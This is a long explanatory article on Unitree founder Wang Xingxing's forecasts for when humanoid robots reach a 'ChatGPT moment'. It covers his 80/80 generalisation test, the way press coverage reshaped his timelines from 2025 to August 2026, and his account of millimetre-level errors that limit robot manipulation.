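# Wang Xingxing's August 2026 forecast for humanoid robots: what he said, how it was reported and how it fits his earlier predictions

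## Wang Xingxing, Unitree and the meaning of a "ChatGPT moment" for robots

Wang Xingxing is the founder and chief executive of Unitree Robotics, a Chinese company that makes four-legged and humanoid robots. On 20 August 2026, the day after Unitree's shares began trading in Shanghai, he told the World Robot Conference in Beijing how long humanoid robots might need to reach their "ChatGPT moment", the point at which they become broadly useful. News coverage gave quite different impressions of the wait. Baptista, in *Robots poised for 'ChatGPT moment,' Unitree CEO says*, described the moment as close, while Fortune's *CEO of viral backflipping robot company says robots are still years from…* (2026) described it as some way off. The Next Web's *Unitree's founder says robots are nearing a 'ChatGPT moment'* reported both that the moment was approaching and that it might still be a decade away.

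The speech supports both readings, since Wang gave a fast case of two to three years and a slow case of five or even ten. But neither timeline means much without a clear definition of a "ChatGPT moment". The phrase is loose, though over the fourteen months before the speech Wang made it specific enough to be close to a test.

### Wang and Unitree

Unitree was founded in August 2016 and is based in Hangzhou. It began with robot dogs and, according to *China's Unitree CEO Wang Xingxing* (Ngo, 2025), started its humanoid project in 2023. In an interview, *Unitree founder Wang Xingxing to People's Daily* (Dou, 2025), Wang explained that early AI did one thing at a time, such as recognising numbers or faces, whereas newer general-purpose models can do many things and so need a versatile body. He also gave a commercial reason for the change, which was that more people like humanoid robots than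 dislike them.

Unitree accounts for nearly 70 percent of global robot dog shipments, according to China Daily's *Advances in AI will strengthen robotics industry* (2025). Wang told a forum in Xi'an in July 2026 that the company's G1, launched in 2024, was the best-selling humanoid in the world, as 任 (2026) reported in *王兴兴：具身智能的"ChatGPT时刻"有望两三年内到来* for the news site Guangming Online. Its price helps. The G1 costs around €11,650, compared with roughly €25,800 for Tesla's Optimus and at least €120,000 for Boston Dynamics' Atlas, according to *Embodied AI*, a study by MERICS, a German research institute on China. Also in July, Wang appeared on the cover of TIME beside a rideable Unitree machine. Few Chinese technology entrepreneurs have had that honour, according to China Daily's *Unitree Robotics founder featured in TIME magazine* (2026).

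Most people know Unitree's robots from their performances at China's televised Spring Festival Gala, where they danced in 2025 and did martial arts in 2026. Some observers have therefore dismissed them as spectacle. Wang disagreed, according to an August 2025 article by the Chinese technology outlet 36Kr, which KrASIA published in English. He said that work in homes and factories was not yet realistic and that "performance and demonstrations are just more achievable at this stage", but that Unitree's largest team was working on practical robots.

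He was speaking at the 2025 World Robot Conference, an annual industry gathering in Beijing. Xinhua's *2025 World Robot Conference Showcases Embodied Intelligence Technology and Humanoid Robots* (2025) describes five days of forums, exhibitions and competitions with more than 200 companies. Wang talked about the ChatGPT moment at the conference in both 2025 and 2026, which allows a fairly direct comparison of what he meant by it.

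### What a robot has to learn

On these occasions, Wang is talking about embodied intelligence, or embodied AI, which is AI that perceives and acts in the physical world through a machine such as a robot. Most robots in Chinese factories do not have it in any strong sense. MERICS points out that they are fixed machines, each built to do one job precisely. A welding arm can repeat the same path all day without being able to recognize a car door, while a robot that tidies a stranger's kitchen has to find the cups, work out where they belong and pick them up without breaking them.

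Kitchens are difficult for robots because they demand generalisation, the ability to succeed with objects, places and tasks a robot was not trained on. Wang told the 2026 conference that many models come close to 100 percent success in a fixed setting after enough training there, but that the rate drops badly once the object or the surroundings change a little. 网易智能's *王兴兴谈具身智能"ChatGPT时刻"* (2026), published by the technology channel of the Chinese internet company NetEase, contains the transcript. In its conference coverage, 中国电子报 (2026), a Chinese electronics newspaper, reported that the robotics entrepreneur Gao Jiyang compares generalisation to the cost of training a new employee. A robot that generalises well needs little instruction before it starts a new job. Gao estimated that a long task in 2026 still took about ten hours of additional training.

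Engineers have two main approaches to the problem. A vision-language-action model, or VLA, takes camera images and an instruction and outputs robot movements. Google DeepMind originated this approach with RT-2, according to MERICS. A world model predicts how a physical scene will change, and developers use those predictions to plan or train a robot's actions. In the version that interested Unitree in 2025, a video model generates footage of a robot tidying a room, and the footage guides a real robot through the same actions.

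Wang He, founder of the robot maker Galbot, told the 2026 conference that a VLA can learn only from data that records the robot's actions, which is scarce. A world model can learn from enormous quantities of ordinary video, but video does not show how many degrees to turn each joint. Galbot is trying to combine the two, 中国电子报 reported. Wang Xingxing has favored world models for some time. He called the VLA design "relatively dumb" in his keynote at the 2025 World Robot Conference, KrASIA reported, though Unitree was experimenting with it too. In March 2026 he was still arguing that world models and video models have greater potential, according to *China's Robotics Firms Race Toward Industry 'ChatGPT Moment'* (Ning, 2026).

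### Where the phrase comes from

OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022. A few months later, Jensen Huang, chief executive of the chip company Nvidia, told an audience at Berkeley that ChatGPT had created an "iPhone moment" for artificial intelligence, as ETCentric's *Nvidia Chief Suggests ChatGPT Marks an AI Inflection Point* (2023) reported that February. In this comparison, ChatGPT was bringing AI to the general public as the iPhone had brought mobile computing. Huang repeated it in his March keynote, which BigDATAwire (2023) reported, and NVIDIA's *GTC Keynote Wrap-Up* mentions it alongside the figure of more than 100 million ChatGPT users. China Daily's *Unitree chief says humanoid AI's 'ChatGPT moment' arriving in 1-2 yrs* (2026) traces the phrase "ChatGPT moment" to Huang's remark and says it generally means a technology's move from concept to widespread adoption.

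Huang later applied the newer phrase to robots, but he has used it loosely. At the CES technology show in January 2025, he said the ChatGPT moment for robotics was "around the corner". A year later, a press release from NVIDIA (2026) quoted him as saying that it "is here", but in his keynote at the same show he said it was "nearly here". Fortune (2026) noted the difference. Part of the problem is that his definition is easy to meet. In a statement quoted in Axios' *ChatGPT moment for physical AI* (2026), he placed the moment at the time "when machines begin to understand, reason and act in the real world". Machines can begin to do that long before people would trust them with household chores.

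The comparison is also ambiguous. As Fortune observed, the models underneath ChatGPT had existed for several years before its release in late 2022, but the release gave ordinary people an easy way to use one. In the strict sense, then, a ChatGPT moment for robots would be the arrival of a product that many people take up. Wang first used the phrase in roughly this sense and later moved away from it.

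### How Wang's definition hardened

In June 2025 Wang still described the "ChatGPT moment" in terms of adoption. He told the news agency Xinhua, in an interview that Ngo reported, that it would come when humanoid robots "truly enter workplaces and homes".

By the World Robot Conference that August, he was describing the moment through examples of what a robot could do. In *Robotics Industry's 'ChatGPT Moment' Could Arrive in One to Five Years* (Liu and Qiao, 2025), a robot in an unfamiliar place follows its owner's instruction and smoothly hands a bottle of water to one person in a large group. *China's Unitree Predicts Robotics' 'ChatGPT Moment' Within Two Years* (tech360.tv, 2025) adds cleaning a room. In the 36Kr article that KrASIA translated, he described a hall full of humanoids walking about freely, any of which a visitor could stop and put to work. The unfamiliar place and the simple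 command matter because they rule out a rehearsed routine. However, none of these examples includes a number, so a robot that delivered a bottle only once would fit the first description.

Wang put a number on the "ChatGPT moment" for robots on 5 November 2025, at the Hongqiao forum in Shanghai. He described it as the point at which a robot, given spoken or written instructions in an unfamiliar everyday setting, completes about 80 percent of its tasks, and he called this a simple idea that was "not necessarily accurate". The fullest account is the Global Times article by 陈, 张 and colleagues (2025), *【"近"观进博】王兴兴:我们一直在推进让机器人"真的干活"*. It includes two conditions that later versions mostly leave out, which are that the robot must have had no training in that setting and must never have seen the objects it has to handle. City News Service's *Unitree Founder Defines 'ChatGPT Moment' for Embodied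 Intelligence* reported the 80 percent and the unfamiliar setting in English, without those two conditions.

Within weeks, Wang added a second 80 percent in an interview with the state broadcaster CCTV, setting a "double 80%" standard: 80 percent success on tasks, in 80 percent of unfamiliar environments. 纯钧 (2025) reported the interview on 12 December in *宇树科技CEO王兴兴:具身智能"ChatGPT时刻"或在未来一两年到来*. Wang said the robot would not need to be perfect, because at that level it would already have shown that its abilities were general. In March 2026 he gave the same figures, with "about" before each, in a passage that IT之家's *宇树王兴兴：具身智能"ChatGPT时刻"有望最快两三年内到来* (2026) quotes. This 80/80 test is much harder than the bottle-of-water test, because the robot has to succeed at most tasks in most places rather than just once.

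Wang has kept to the test since, though his wording has varied. In July 2026 he spoke only of "most" unfamiliar settings. In the August speech he gave two versions a few sentences apart, according to the transcript from 网易智能. He first imagined a robot completing about 80 percent of tasks in "any" unfamiliar environment or home, then restated the criterion as about 80 percent of tasks in 80 percent of unfamiliar settings. China Science Daily printed the "any" version in *王兴兴：具身智能"ChatGPT时刻"最快两三年到来* (高, 2026). A month later, in Hangzhou, Wang again gave both 80 percent figures, according to 财联社's *王兴兴发声，事关机器人核心瓶颈* (2026).

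### What passes and what does not

The same robot could satisfy one wording but not the other. Suppose testers take three robots to 100 homes that none of the robots has been in before.

| Invented robot | Tasks completed | Average over all homes | "80% of settings" | "Any setting" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 80% in 80 homes, none in the other 20 | 64% | Passes | Fails |
| B | 75% in every home | 75% | Fails | Fails |
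| C | 80% in every home | 80% | Passes | Passes |

Robot A passes the 80/80 test although it completes fewer tasks overall than Robot B, which fails, because the test counts only how many homes meet the threshold, not how far the rest fall below it. Many buyers would sensibly prefer B, since one household in five would get nothing from A. A robot that completed every task in 79 homes and 79 percent of tasks in the other 21 would average almost 96 percent but, on a strict count, still fail by one home. Wang says "about 80 percent", so a lenient judge might pass Robot B, and the result would then depend partly on the judge.

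The figure of 80 percent of tasks is also ambiguous, because in November 2025 Wang moved within a few sentences from the share of tasks a robot can do to how often it succeeds. A robot that does eight out of ten household chores every time and can never do the other two scores 80 percent, but so does one that can do all ten and botches each of them one time in five. The owner of the first robot soon learns what to ask for, while the owner of the second can never quite rely on it for anything.

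Wang also has not said which tasks count. His examples are mostly errands, such as fetching a glass of water or taking something to a person across the room. In the transcript of the August speech, the robot moves a box of medicine on request. A test made up of errands would be far easier to pass than one that included cooking dinner or changing a bed.

The result also depends on whether second attempts are allowed. If Robot B could retry each failed task once, with the same 75 percent chance of success, its score would rise to about 94 percent and it would pass comfortably.

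The 80/80 test mainly measures generalisation and leaves out speed. Gao treats speed, precision and generalisation as three separate measures of whether robots are ready for productive work, and puts current robots at 70 to 80 percent of human efficiency, 中国电子报 reported. A robot that took an hour to clear a table could pass the test, even though Wang's August speech named low efficiency, alongside weak generalisation, as a reason Unitree had not yet deployed its robots widely. The test also does not distinguish between kinds of failure, although in a home dropping a kettle is worse than giving up on a task. Wang told Dou in 2025 that robots would take longer to enter homes because of ethical and safety concerns, which suggests that he does not expect technical success alone to be enough.

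A laboratory prototype could also pass before any product was on sale. Wang allowed for this in November 2025, when he said the breakthrough might come from his own company or from any laboratory in the world. In his account, mass adoption comes afterwards. He said in Hangzhou that once robots reach the threshold, companies and governments everywhere will pour resources into the industry.

He did not name anyone to run the test in any of these statements. This matters because company videos are not dependable evidence. MERICS warns that humanoids in impressive demonstrations seldom act on their own, and that often engineers have programmed the movements in advance or a person is controlling the robot remotely. A credible trial would need outsiders to choose the homes and tasks and to make sure that nobody was operating the robot.

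## Wang's forecasts before August 2026 and the origin of the 2027 date

Between June 2025 and July 2026, Wang gave a new timeline for robots every couple of months, and the figures varied widely: one or two years, one to three, three to five, and at most ten. Some of this variation is real, but much of it comes from how the forecasts were phrased and how reporters changed the phrasing. "At the fastest, two years" sets an earliest date but no latest one, whereas "within two years" sets a latest date. "Two years if things go fast" sets neither, because it depends on a condition whose likelihood isn't given. An editor can turn any of these into another by cutting two or three words, and such cuts contributed a good deal to the 2027 date.

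### June 2025: the chores before the "moment"

In late June 2025 Wang told Xinhua that robots would acquire general abilities for commercial and household use "within the next year or two", as Ngo reported. Counted from the interview, that period ends in June 2027. In the same interview Wang placed the ChatGPT moment later, saying it "still requires some time", because he then used the term for the point at which humanoids truly enter workplaces and homes.

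His examples of those abilities were tidying rooms and delivering items. About seven weeks later, at the World Robot Conference, he defined the ChatGPT moment itself by almost the same chores. His predicted date for the moment therefore moved closer, although he was no more hopeful about robots and, if anything, less so. In June he said that robots "will" manage such chores in a year or two, but in August he allowed up to five years.

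### The August 2025 conference

Wang spoke at the conference on Saturday 9 August. Geopolitechs' *Current Robot‘s Embodied AI Remain Inadequate* (2025) translates the speech and two interviews from around the same time into English. In the translation, Wang says that the ChatGPT moment could come "in 1-3 years if fast, or 3-5 years at most". His forecast a year later also had a fast case and a slow case, but in 2025 the slow case was also an upper limit.

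The introduction to the translation wrongly places Wang at the World Artificial Intelligence Conference, a different event, and wrongly gives two to five years for a breakthrough. In the speech itself, Wang listed development priorities for a period of two to five years, such as end-to-end AI models and cheaper, longer-lasting hardware. The translation looks sound, however, because it matches journalists' independent reports. The Star's *Humanoid robots still lack AI technology, Unitree CEO says* (2025), a Bloomberg report, quotes Wang as saying that the industry seemed to be "one to three years before chatGPT emerged" and knew its direction, though nobody had got there yet. Both points appear in the translated speech, in the same order.

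Press reports over the next two days gave four different timelines. tech360.tv put "within two years" in its headline, The Star gave one to three years, and Liu and Qiao gave one to five. *Unitree CEO Says Humanoid Robots 'ChatGPT Moment' Could Arrive in 3–5 Years* (zhangxinyue, 2025), written for the technology outlet TMTPost, gave three to five years at the top and one to three further down. None of these reporters had to invent anything, and three of the four timelines come from one sentence in the translation. One to three years is the fast half of that sentence, three to five is the slow half, and one to five joins the two.

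tech360.tv, which took its story from the South China Morning Post, quotes Wang as saying that if things developed fast, the moment could come in "the next year or two, or maybe two to three years". Chinese speakers often give rough numbers in such pairs, and the translator probably merged both pairs into "1-3 years". The headline includes only the first pair and omits the "if". The article also leaves out the slow case, so its readers would have taken two years as the expected wait, when it was the more optimistic of Wang's two estimates for fast development.

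"One to five years" gives both ends of Wang's range accurately but omits that he tied the near end to fast progress. Liu and Qiao attribute this range to an interview with several media outlets rather than the speech, so he seems to have given much the same forecast twice.

The interviews caused a different kind of confusion, because Wang used similar numbers in them for different events.

| Occasion in August 2025 | Years | What the figure referred to |
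|---|---|---|
| Conference speech | 1–3 if fast, 3–5 at most | The ChatGPT moment |
| Conference speech | 2–5 | Priorities for models, hardware and computing power |
| Group interview at the conference | 1–5 | The ChatGPT moment |
| NetEase interview | 2–3 if fast, perhaps 3–5 if slower | Significant changes once robots can do human-like work |
| NetEase interview | 2–3 | Shipments of hundreds of thousands or even millions a year, given a breakthrough |
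| People's Daily interview | 3–5 | Noticeable progress, with homes taking longer |

The People's Daily interviewer asked how long it would take to break through the bottleneck holding back large-scale adoption. Wang replied that the industry was hard to predict, that there might be noticeable progress in three to five years, and that ordinary households would take longer. This is much weaker than predicting a breakthrough in three to five years. The South China Morning Post kept this distinction in its report on the interview, which a blog reproduced as climateerinvest's *Founder of China’s Unitree sees lack of advanced AI as biggest roadblock* (2025). The report described "significant progress" in that period and said separately that the ChatGPT moment had yet to arrive.

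The three-to-five-year figure in TMTPost's headline most likely came from the slower estimate in the speech. It could not have come from this interview, because TMTPost's article appeared on 9 August and People's Daily published the interview on Wednesday 13 August.

The same TMTPost headline included a forecast of a million robots shipped a year. Wang told NetEase that the industry could keep doubling its shipments each year, and that hundreds of thousands or even millions a year were possible within two to three years if there was a technological breakthrough. zhangxinyue mentioned the breakthrough lower down, but the opening sentence combines the million from this conditional statement with the three-to-five-year wait from another.

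Wang also told People's Daily that six months earlier he would not have believed Unitree's robots could compete in combat matches. He had expected that to take a year or two, but it took a few months. This is a reason to distrust timelines, including his own. However, the unexpected progress was in movement. In the speech, he explained that the fighting robots switch among 15 to 20 motion sequences and stay upright when hit. That is hard, but it does not require a robot to find the cups in an unfamiliar home. Rapid progress in boxing is therefore poor evidence about generalisation, which the ChatGPT moment depends on.

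His comparison with the years before ChatGPT was also easy to misread. Wang was saying that robot AI had reached the stage language models were at one to three years before ChatGPT's release, or between late 2019 and late 2021. Robots would have their own ChatGPT moment one to three years later only if they advanced at the same pace as language models. MENA TECH's *Major Robotics CEO Says Humanoid Robots Still Lack Real Artificial Intelligence* leaves out that assumption and prints, as a direct quotation, that the industry is "one to three years away from our own version of ChatGPT". This made little difference in August, since Wang's explicit fast case also ran to three years.

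### Did Wang already give a ten-year limit in 2025?

An account of the August 2025 conference by Jacqueline Du, an analyst at Goldman Sachs, is harder to reconcile with Wang's other early forecasts. According to her account, as relayed by the financial blog ZeroHedge (2025), Wang said in his speech at the opening ceremony that the ChatGPT moment was "at least 2-3 years away, but not more than 10 years away". If that is right, he was already using almost the same range in 2025 as in August 2026, and the ten-year figure that attracted attention in 2026 was not a retreat.

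The translated speech suggests otherwise. It gives a range of one to five years, and none of The Star, tech360.tv, Liu and Qiao, or TMTPost mentions ten. Still, Du attended the conference and may have been reporting different remarks. She places them at the opening ceremony, and the conference opened on Friday 8 August, but The Star and tech360.tv both date Wang's remarks to the Saturday. He may have spoken twice, or Du may have used "opening ceremony" loosely. She does not seem to have heard the figure from Wang in person, as ZeroHedge lists nine companies whose executives she met, and Unitree is not among them.

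The blog's own summary adds to the confusion by giving nearly the same numbers, two to three years and "certainly less than ten", as Du's personal view of when humanoids will enter the real world. She may have agreed with Wang, or somebody may have attributed one person's estimate to the other. A single secondhand sentence does not outweigh a full translation that several press quotations support, but it leaves open the possibility that Wang had mentioned ten years before 2026.

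### The "if" of November and the forecast of December

Wang was gloomier in September 2025. At the Inclusion Bund Conference in Shanghai, he called the field of getting AI to do real work a "barren desert" with perhaps a few blades of grass, as zhangxinyue reported in *AI Has the Power to Transform Robotics* (2025).

On 5 November, Wang told the Hongqiao forum that "if someone can achieve this goal next year or the year after," they would undoubtedly lead the world in embodied AI, according to City News Service. The goal was his new 80 percent threshold, and the two years were 2026 and 2027. Wang was predicting who would lead if the threshold were reached in that time, not when it would be reached, although the remark can sound like a forecast for 2027. He presumably thought 2026 or 2027 possible, since he mentioned them, but he didn't say that either was likely.

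Other remarks at the forum support the cautious reading. Wang said that embodied-intelligence models were developing "a bit slowly", according to TipRanks' *Humanoids Only Three Years Away From ‘ChatGPT’ Moment, Claims Unitree Robotics*, even though whole-body control had clearly improved that year. He also repeated his comparison of the field to the period one to three years before ChatGPT. TipRanks reported this as a forecast of one to three years and, in the headline, as "only three years away". Wang had given the same range when he first made the comparison three months earlier, so he was evidently using it to describe how immature the field was rather than to predict a date.

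In a CCTV interview that 纯钧 reported on 12 December, Wang forecast that the ChatGPT moment could be expected within the next one or two years. The report includes no condition or slow case, but its wording is tentative. The verb 有望 means roughly "there is hope that", and the headline includes 或, "perhaps". The report also paraphrases Wang. Given how the two halves of the August forecast were reported, it is quite possible that he mentioned a longer wait and the reporter left it out.

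If he did not, the forecast is odd, because the target got harder while the date got closer. In August Wang had allowed up to five years for a robot to deliver a bottle of water, but by December he expected one to pass the 80/80 test in one or two years. 纯钧 mentions no technical advance in between that would explain the change.

### How "within two years" became 2027

The 2027 date comes from counting two years forward from the June interview, the August conference and the December report, which gives June, August and December 2027. The November sentence refers to 2027 directly, as "the year after" next.

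Four statements in six months point to 2027, but together they make the date look better supported than it is. The June 2025 statement is about chores, and Wang then placed the ChatGPT moment later. The August figure is only half of a fast case, and the November statement is conditional. Only the December forecast concerns the ChatGPT moment and gives a period ending in 2027 without a stated condition, and it is known from a reporter's hopeful paraphrase. A fair summary is that Wang thought a breakthrough by 2027 was possible, and in December 2025 perhaps likely.

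Later coverage nevertheless kept the short version of the forecast. In August 2026 The Next Web contrasted Wang's new range with the year before, when "he was talking about two years", but did not mention that in 2025 he had also allowed for five. According to the page title of TechRadar's October 2026 article *Robots could get a ‘ChatGPT moment’*, Wang said the breakthrough could happen in 2027, while the headline gives one to two years. Counted from October 2026, that range runs to October 2028, so here too 2027 is only the early part of it.

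### February 2026: a decade for adoption

In February 2026, Wang said a different milestone, the large-scale commercial adoption of robots, was three to five years away and no more than ten, TechNode reported. He compared the technology at the time to a ten-year-old child.

The obstacles he listed show that he meant a different event from the ChatGPT moment. One of them, weak generalisation, holds back both events. The other two, low production yields for core components and a lack of standardised uses for the robots, would not stop a single prototype from passing the 80/80 test. They do hold back adoption, which needs factories that can make reliable robots in large numbers and customers with suitable jobs for them. Unitree expected to ship 10,000 to 20,000 humanoids in 2026.

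The February estimate is therefore compatible with the December one. A breakthrough by the end of 2027 would come more than a year before early 2029, the earliest date for large-scale adoption. The two estimates are easy to confuse, partly because Wang's definition of the ChatGPT moment changed. A reader who still used his June 2025 description would take the February remark for a forecast of that moment, with an outer limit of ten years. The February remark is better evidence than the Goldman account that Wang had a ten-year timescale in mind before August 2026, but only for adoption.

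### March to July 2026: "at the fastest"

On 17 March 2026 Wang spoke at GTC, Nvidia's developer conference. 新浪网's *王兴兴GTC最新演讲* (2026) contains an edited Chinese version of the talk with a reporter's summary. According to the summary, Wang said that the industry was still a clear distance from the ChatGPT moment and predicted that the tipping point could come, "at the fastest", in one to two or two to three years. The South China Morning Post had quoted the same two ranges seven months earlier, but this time they were a minimum and came without the five-year limit.

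The talk helps explain why the fast case was not getting any nearer. Wang named three problems the industry still had to solve. Models could not yet represent a wide enough range of tasks and movements, so robots could not carry them out well. Models also made poor use of data. Recordings from real robots were scarce, and he wanted developers to train first on internet video and simulation. In his view, collecting more data would not be enough. A company with ten thousand robots and ten thousand people gathering data might still get poor results, because the quality of the data and the robots' hardware and sensors vary so much.

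The third problem was reinforcement learning, in which a robot learns by trial and error from a reward signal. Engineers often train a robot to perform one movement, then throw the data away and start again for the next. Wang wanted each round of training to build on the last, and had made the same complaint in his August 2025 speech. His view of data had shifted somewhat. In that speech he had said that the issue was models, not data, and tech360.tv reported that he called the available training data sufficient. But he still expected better models to solve the problem, and he said nobody had one that generalised well.

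Another March report, by the Chinese technology site IT之家, had "two or three years at the fastest" in its headline, without the shorter pair. On 2 April CGTN's *Unitree Robotics founder* (2026) reported that the moment "could arrive within the next two to three years", together with the 80/80 test. CGTN, the international arm of Chinese state television, did not name the occasion. Its wording is close to the IT之家 headline but omits "at the fastest". An English-speaking reader would therefore have expected the breakthrough by April 2029 if all went to plan, although the Chinese headline gave two or three years only as the best case.

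Wang used the qualifier again on 22 July at a World Internet Conference forum on the "digital Silk Road" in Xi'an. He said humanoids had gone from walking, dancing and fighting to simple services, and that the ChatGPT moment could come in two to three years at the fastest. *宇樹：具身智慧「ChatGPT 時刻」或最快 2~3 年內到來* (2026), from Taiwan's TechNews, includes "at the fastest" in both headline and text. Guangming Online's headline omits it, giving "within two or three years".

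Even the full phrase is slightly ambiguous, because the Chinese combines 最快, "at the fastest", with 内, "within". Read strictly, it means that in the best case the breakthrough could come at any time in the following two to three years. The more natural reading is that Wang did not expect it before the middle of 2028. Either way, the phrase describes only the favourable outcome. Wang gave no slow case in the forecasts reported in March, April and July, so when he spoke in Beijing on 20 August, his last clear upper limit on the wait for the ChatGPT moment was the five years he had given the previous summer.

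## What Wang said in Beijing on 20 August 2026

Wang opened the main forum that day with a talk called "From exhibit to product: the next ten years of the humanoid robot industry", according to DoNews's *王兴兴：机器人的进化速度正在大幅提升* (2026). Unitree's shares had closed their first day of trading 460 percent above the issue price. The forecast takes up one sentence of the speech, much of which was about products, including a three-metre machine that carries a person and a humanoid prototype that runs at 12.65 metres per second.

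Just before giving his timeline, Wang said many people ask when general-purpose robots will really enter daily life and people's homes, and he named poor generalisation as the biggest bottleneck worldwide.

### The forecast sentence

In the transcript that 网易智能 published and Sina carried, the sentence begins "我希望，未来快的话可能需要2到3年" (closely translated, "I hope that in future, if fast, it may take 2 to 3 years") and continues "慢的话可能需要5年甚至10年" ("if slow, it may take 5 or even 10 years").

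The translator added the "it" in the English, because the Chinese sentence doesn't name what will take this long. Wang had been asked about homes, so he could have meant the arrival of robots in homes, which is how 凤凰网's *宇树科技王兴兴* (2026) interprets the sentence. But in the next sentence he turned to his 80 percent criterion and said that a robot meeting it would more or less be the ChatGPT moment. In *2026世界机器人大会 专题* (吴, 路 and colleagues, 2026), the timeline and the criterion form one continuous sentence. The ChatGPT moment is therefore the more natural reading. The difference matters because Wang expects mass adoption to come after that moment.

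"I hope" fits oddly with the second half of the sentence, since Wang presumably does not hope for a ten-year wait. He may have meant it only for the fast case, or used it loosely, as English speakers use "hopefully". The fast case is partly a wish on either reading. 金羊网's *具身智能的"ChatGPT时刻"何时到来？* (2026) follows the first and reports that the breakthrough might "ideally" take two to three years.

The two conditions, 快的话 and 慢的话, mean "if fast" and "if slow". "If fast" is looser than the "at the fastest" (最快) of March and July because it does not rule out a quicker result. Wang did not say what fast or slow progress would look like along the way, so someone checking the forecast in 2027 would struggle to tell which case was under way.

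Each half also contains 可能 ("may"). Wang probably meant it as ordinary caution, since Chinese speakers often use the word to soften statements. Taken literally, it would mean that even fast progress might not bring the breakthrough within three years.

In Wang's slow case, the word 甚至 ("even") marks ten years as the longest time he was considering, but not as a limit. In August 2025 his slow case was three to five years "at most". A year later he doubled the longest figure and dropped "at most".

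Counted from the day of the speech, the fast case runs from August 2028 to August 2029 and the slow case from August 2031 to August 2036. Neither covers the two years in between, most likely because Wang Xingxing was speaking in round numbers. He gave no single date, but Wang He of Galbot said at the same forum that the industry could hope to reach its ChatGPT moment in 2028, according to 吴 and colleagues.

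Wang Xingxing gave no probability for either case, so an average wait can't be calculated from his forecast alone. What he said is consistent with both short and long averages. If, for example, the fast case takes two and a half years and the slow case seven and a half, the average wait is three and a half years if the fast case has an 80 percent chance, and six and a half years if it has a 20 percent chance.

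### How far the transcripts agree

An edited transcript in 雷峰网's *王兴兴上市后首次公开演讲* (2026) has nearly the same sentence, including "I hope" and both uses of "may", but its slow case is "five or ten years" (五年或者十年), without "even". 电子产品世界's *从展品走向产品，王兴兴预判人形机器人的下一个十年* (2026), which reworks the whole speech, also has "or". The Paper's *具身智能的"ChatGPT时刻"何时到来？* (2026) paraphrases the forecast with "even", as the 网易智能 transcript does. "Even" makes ten years a more remote prospect than five, which "or" does not, but one disputed word is not enough to show how seriously Wang took a ten-year wait.

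The transcripts also disagree about when Unitree began work on video-based world models. According to 网易智能 and 雷峰网, Wang said that the company started in early 2020, was disappointed by the end of that year, set the work aside for a while and resumed it in 2025. 电子产品世界 gives 2024 for both the start and the disappointment. That is much more plausible, because a break from late 2020 to 2025 seems too long to call "a while", and DoNews also dates the company's big push on AI models to early 2024. If 网易智能 and 雷峰网 made the same mistake, they may have used the same automatic transcription, which would make their agreement on other points weaker evidence. Still, every version of the forecast gives two to three years for the fast case and both five and ten years for the slow one.

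### The last few centimetres

Wang also said that robots do so much worse outside the setting they trained in because the AI model's inputs and outputs are poorly aligned with the real robot. He meant physical alignment. The cup's actual position has to match the model's estimate, and the hand has to go where the model sends it.

A mismatch does little harm for most of a task. Wang said a robot told to carry an object across a room or fit two parts together generally gets the broad movement right. But in the last few centimetres, or even millimetres, when the robot has almost got hold of the object, it cannot correct the remaining error or make good use of touch, and the success rate drops sharply.

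He contrasted this with language models, which work on text encoded as numbers. A computer can turn a sentence into numbers and back without changing a letter, so Wang described the models' input and output as lossless. A robot introduces errors both when it senses and when it moves. For example, its camera may place a cup four millimetres too far to the left, and its arm may then stop three millimetres short. According to China Science Daily, his point was that the error accumulates with every cycle of sensing and movement.

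The contrast holds for encoding, but a language model can encode text losslessly and still give a wrong answer, and an early mistake in a long calculation can make everything after it wrong. A more important difference may be that software can often check or undo a mistake in text, whereas a robot that knocks over a glass has changed the problem it must solve.

Errors need not accumulate in a robot either, if it checks its camera image after each movement and corrects the position of its hand. This works less well at the end of a reach, where the hand often hides the object from the camera and the robot has to rely on touch. That helps to explain why the difficulty is concentrated in the last few centimetres.

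Wang's account is incomplete. Physical error alone cannot explain why the robot's success rate falls in a new setting, because it has the same imperfect camera and motors in the fixed setting, where it succeeds nearly every time. The model probably learns in training to compensate for errors with particular objects in a particular place, and this does not carry over to a different cup on a different shelf. If so, much of the cause is what the model has learned, even though the failure appears in the last few centimetres.

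Gao Jiyang's talk at the same forum supports this view. He said the industry could reliably handle work that needs centimetre accuracy, but that millimetre-level work still needed a breakthrough. According to 吴 and colleagues, he also said that trial-and-error training on dozens of robots at once could bring the accuracy down to millimetres and raise task success to 99.9 percent. That would help a factory that wants one job done well, but it would help less with a robot entering a stranger's home, because developers need to know the job before they can do the extra training.

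Unitree's own demonstration in the speech also took place in a familiar setting. Wang showed a robot tidying a meeting room, the same one where the company had mainly collected its data and done its training. One model switched among seven or eight tasks and carried on when someone interfered. People could mess up the room however they liked and the robot would restore it.

Wang has kept to this diagnosis. In September he said that whoever eliminated the errors of a few millimetres would have completely solved the problem of robots, 财联社 reported. In October he described planning and navigation as already fairly well solved, according to 中华网's *王兴兴：全世界对AI信仰还不够* (2026). The September claim goes too far, even by his own account. In Beijing he said that the meeting-room robot was slow and not very smooth because its model has to compute each movement as it goes, and better accuracy alone would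 not fix that.

### How small errors add up

A robot can be good at each step of a task and still fail to complete it. To fetch a box of medicine, for example, a robot has to find the shelf, walk to it, pick out the right box, reach for it, grip it, lift it clear, turn, carry it, lower it and let go. If each of these ten steps succeeds 98 percent of the time and one failure ruins the task, the chance of finishing is 0.98¹⁰, or about 82 percent. At 95 percent per step, it is about 60 percent.

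| Success at each step | Whole task, 10 steps | Whole task, 20 steps |
|---|---|---|
| 99% | 90% | 82% |
| 98% | 82% | 67% |
| 95% | 60% | 36% |
| 90% | 35% | 12% |

These figures are illustrative and do not come from Wang, but they show how a modest loss of accuracy in a new home could produce the steep falls he described. To reach the 80 percent task-completion rate in his 80/80 test, a robot would need to succeed at almost 98 percent of steps in ten-step tasks and almost 99 percent in twenty-step tasks. On ten-step tasks, a robot that succeeds at 98 percent of steps in its training room and 95 percent elsewhere would pass in the training room and fail elsewhere, although an observer watching a single step would hardly notice the difference.

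The calculation assumes that steps fail independently and that the robot never recovers, which is too harsh. Suppose a robot with 95 percent success per step could notice each failure and retry the step once with the same chance of success. Its success rate would rise to 99.75 percent per step and about 98 percent for the whole ten-step task. In practice a second attempt is often harder, since the box may have fallen behind the shelf. But the size of the gain suggests that learning to notice and repair mistakes could matter as much as making fewer of them. This also fits Wang's complaint that robots cannot correct the final error.

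### The "self-evolving" loop

As a remedy, Wang proposed having AI do much of the work of developing robots. 雷峰网 reported that he had first presented the idea at a lunch on 19 August to mark Unitree's listing. In his slides he called it "physical AI robot self-evolution V1.0" and, according to 网易智能, labelled it 预研, or preliminary research.

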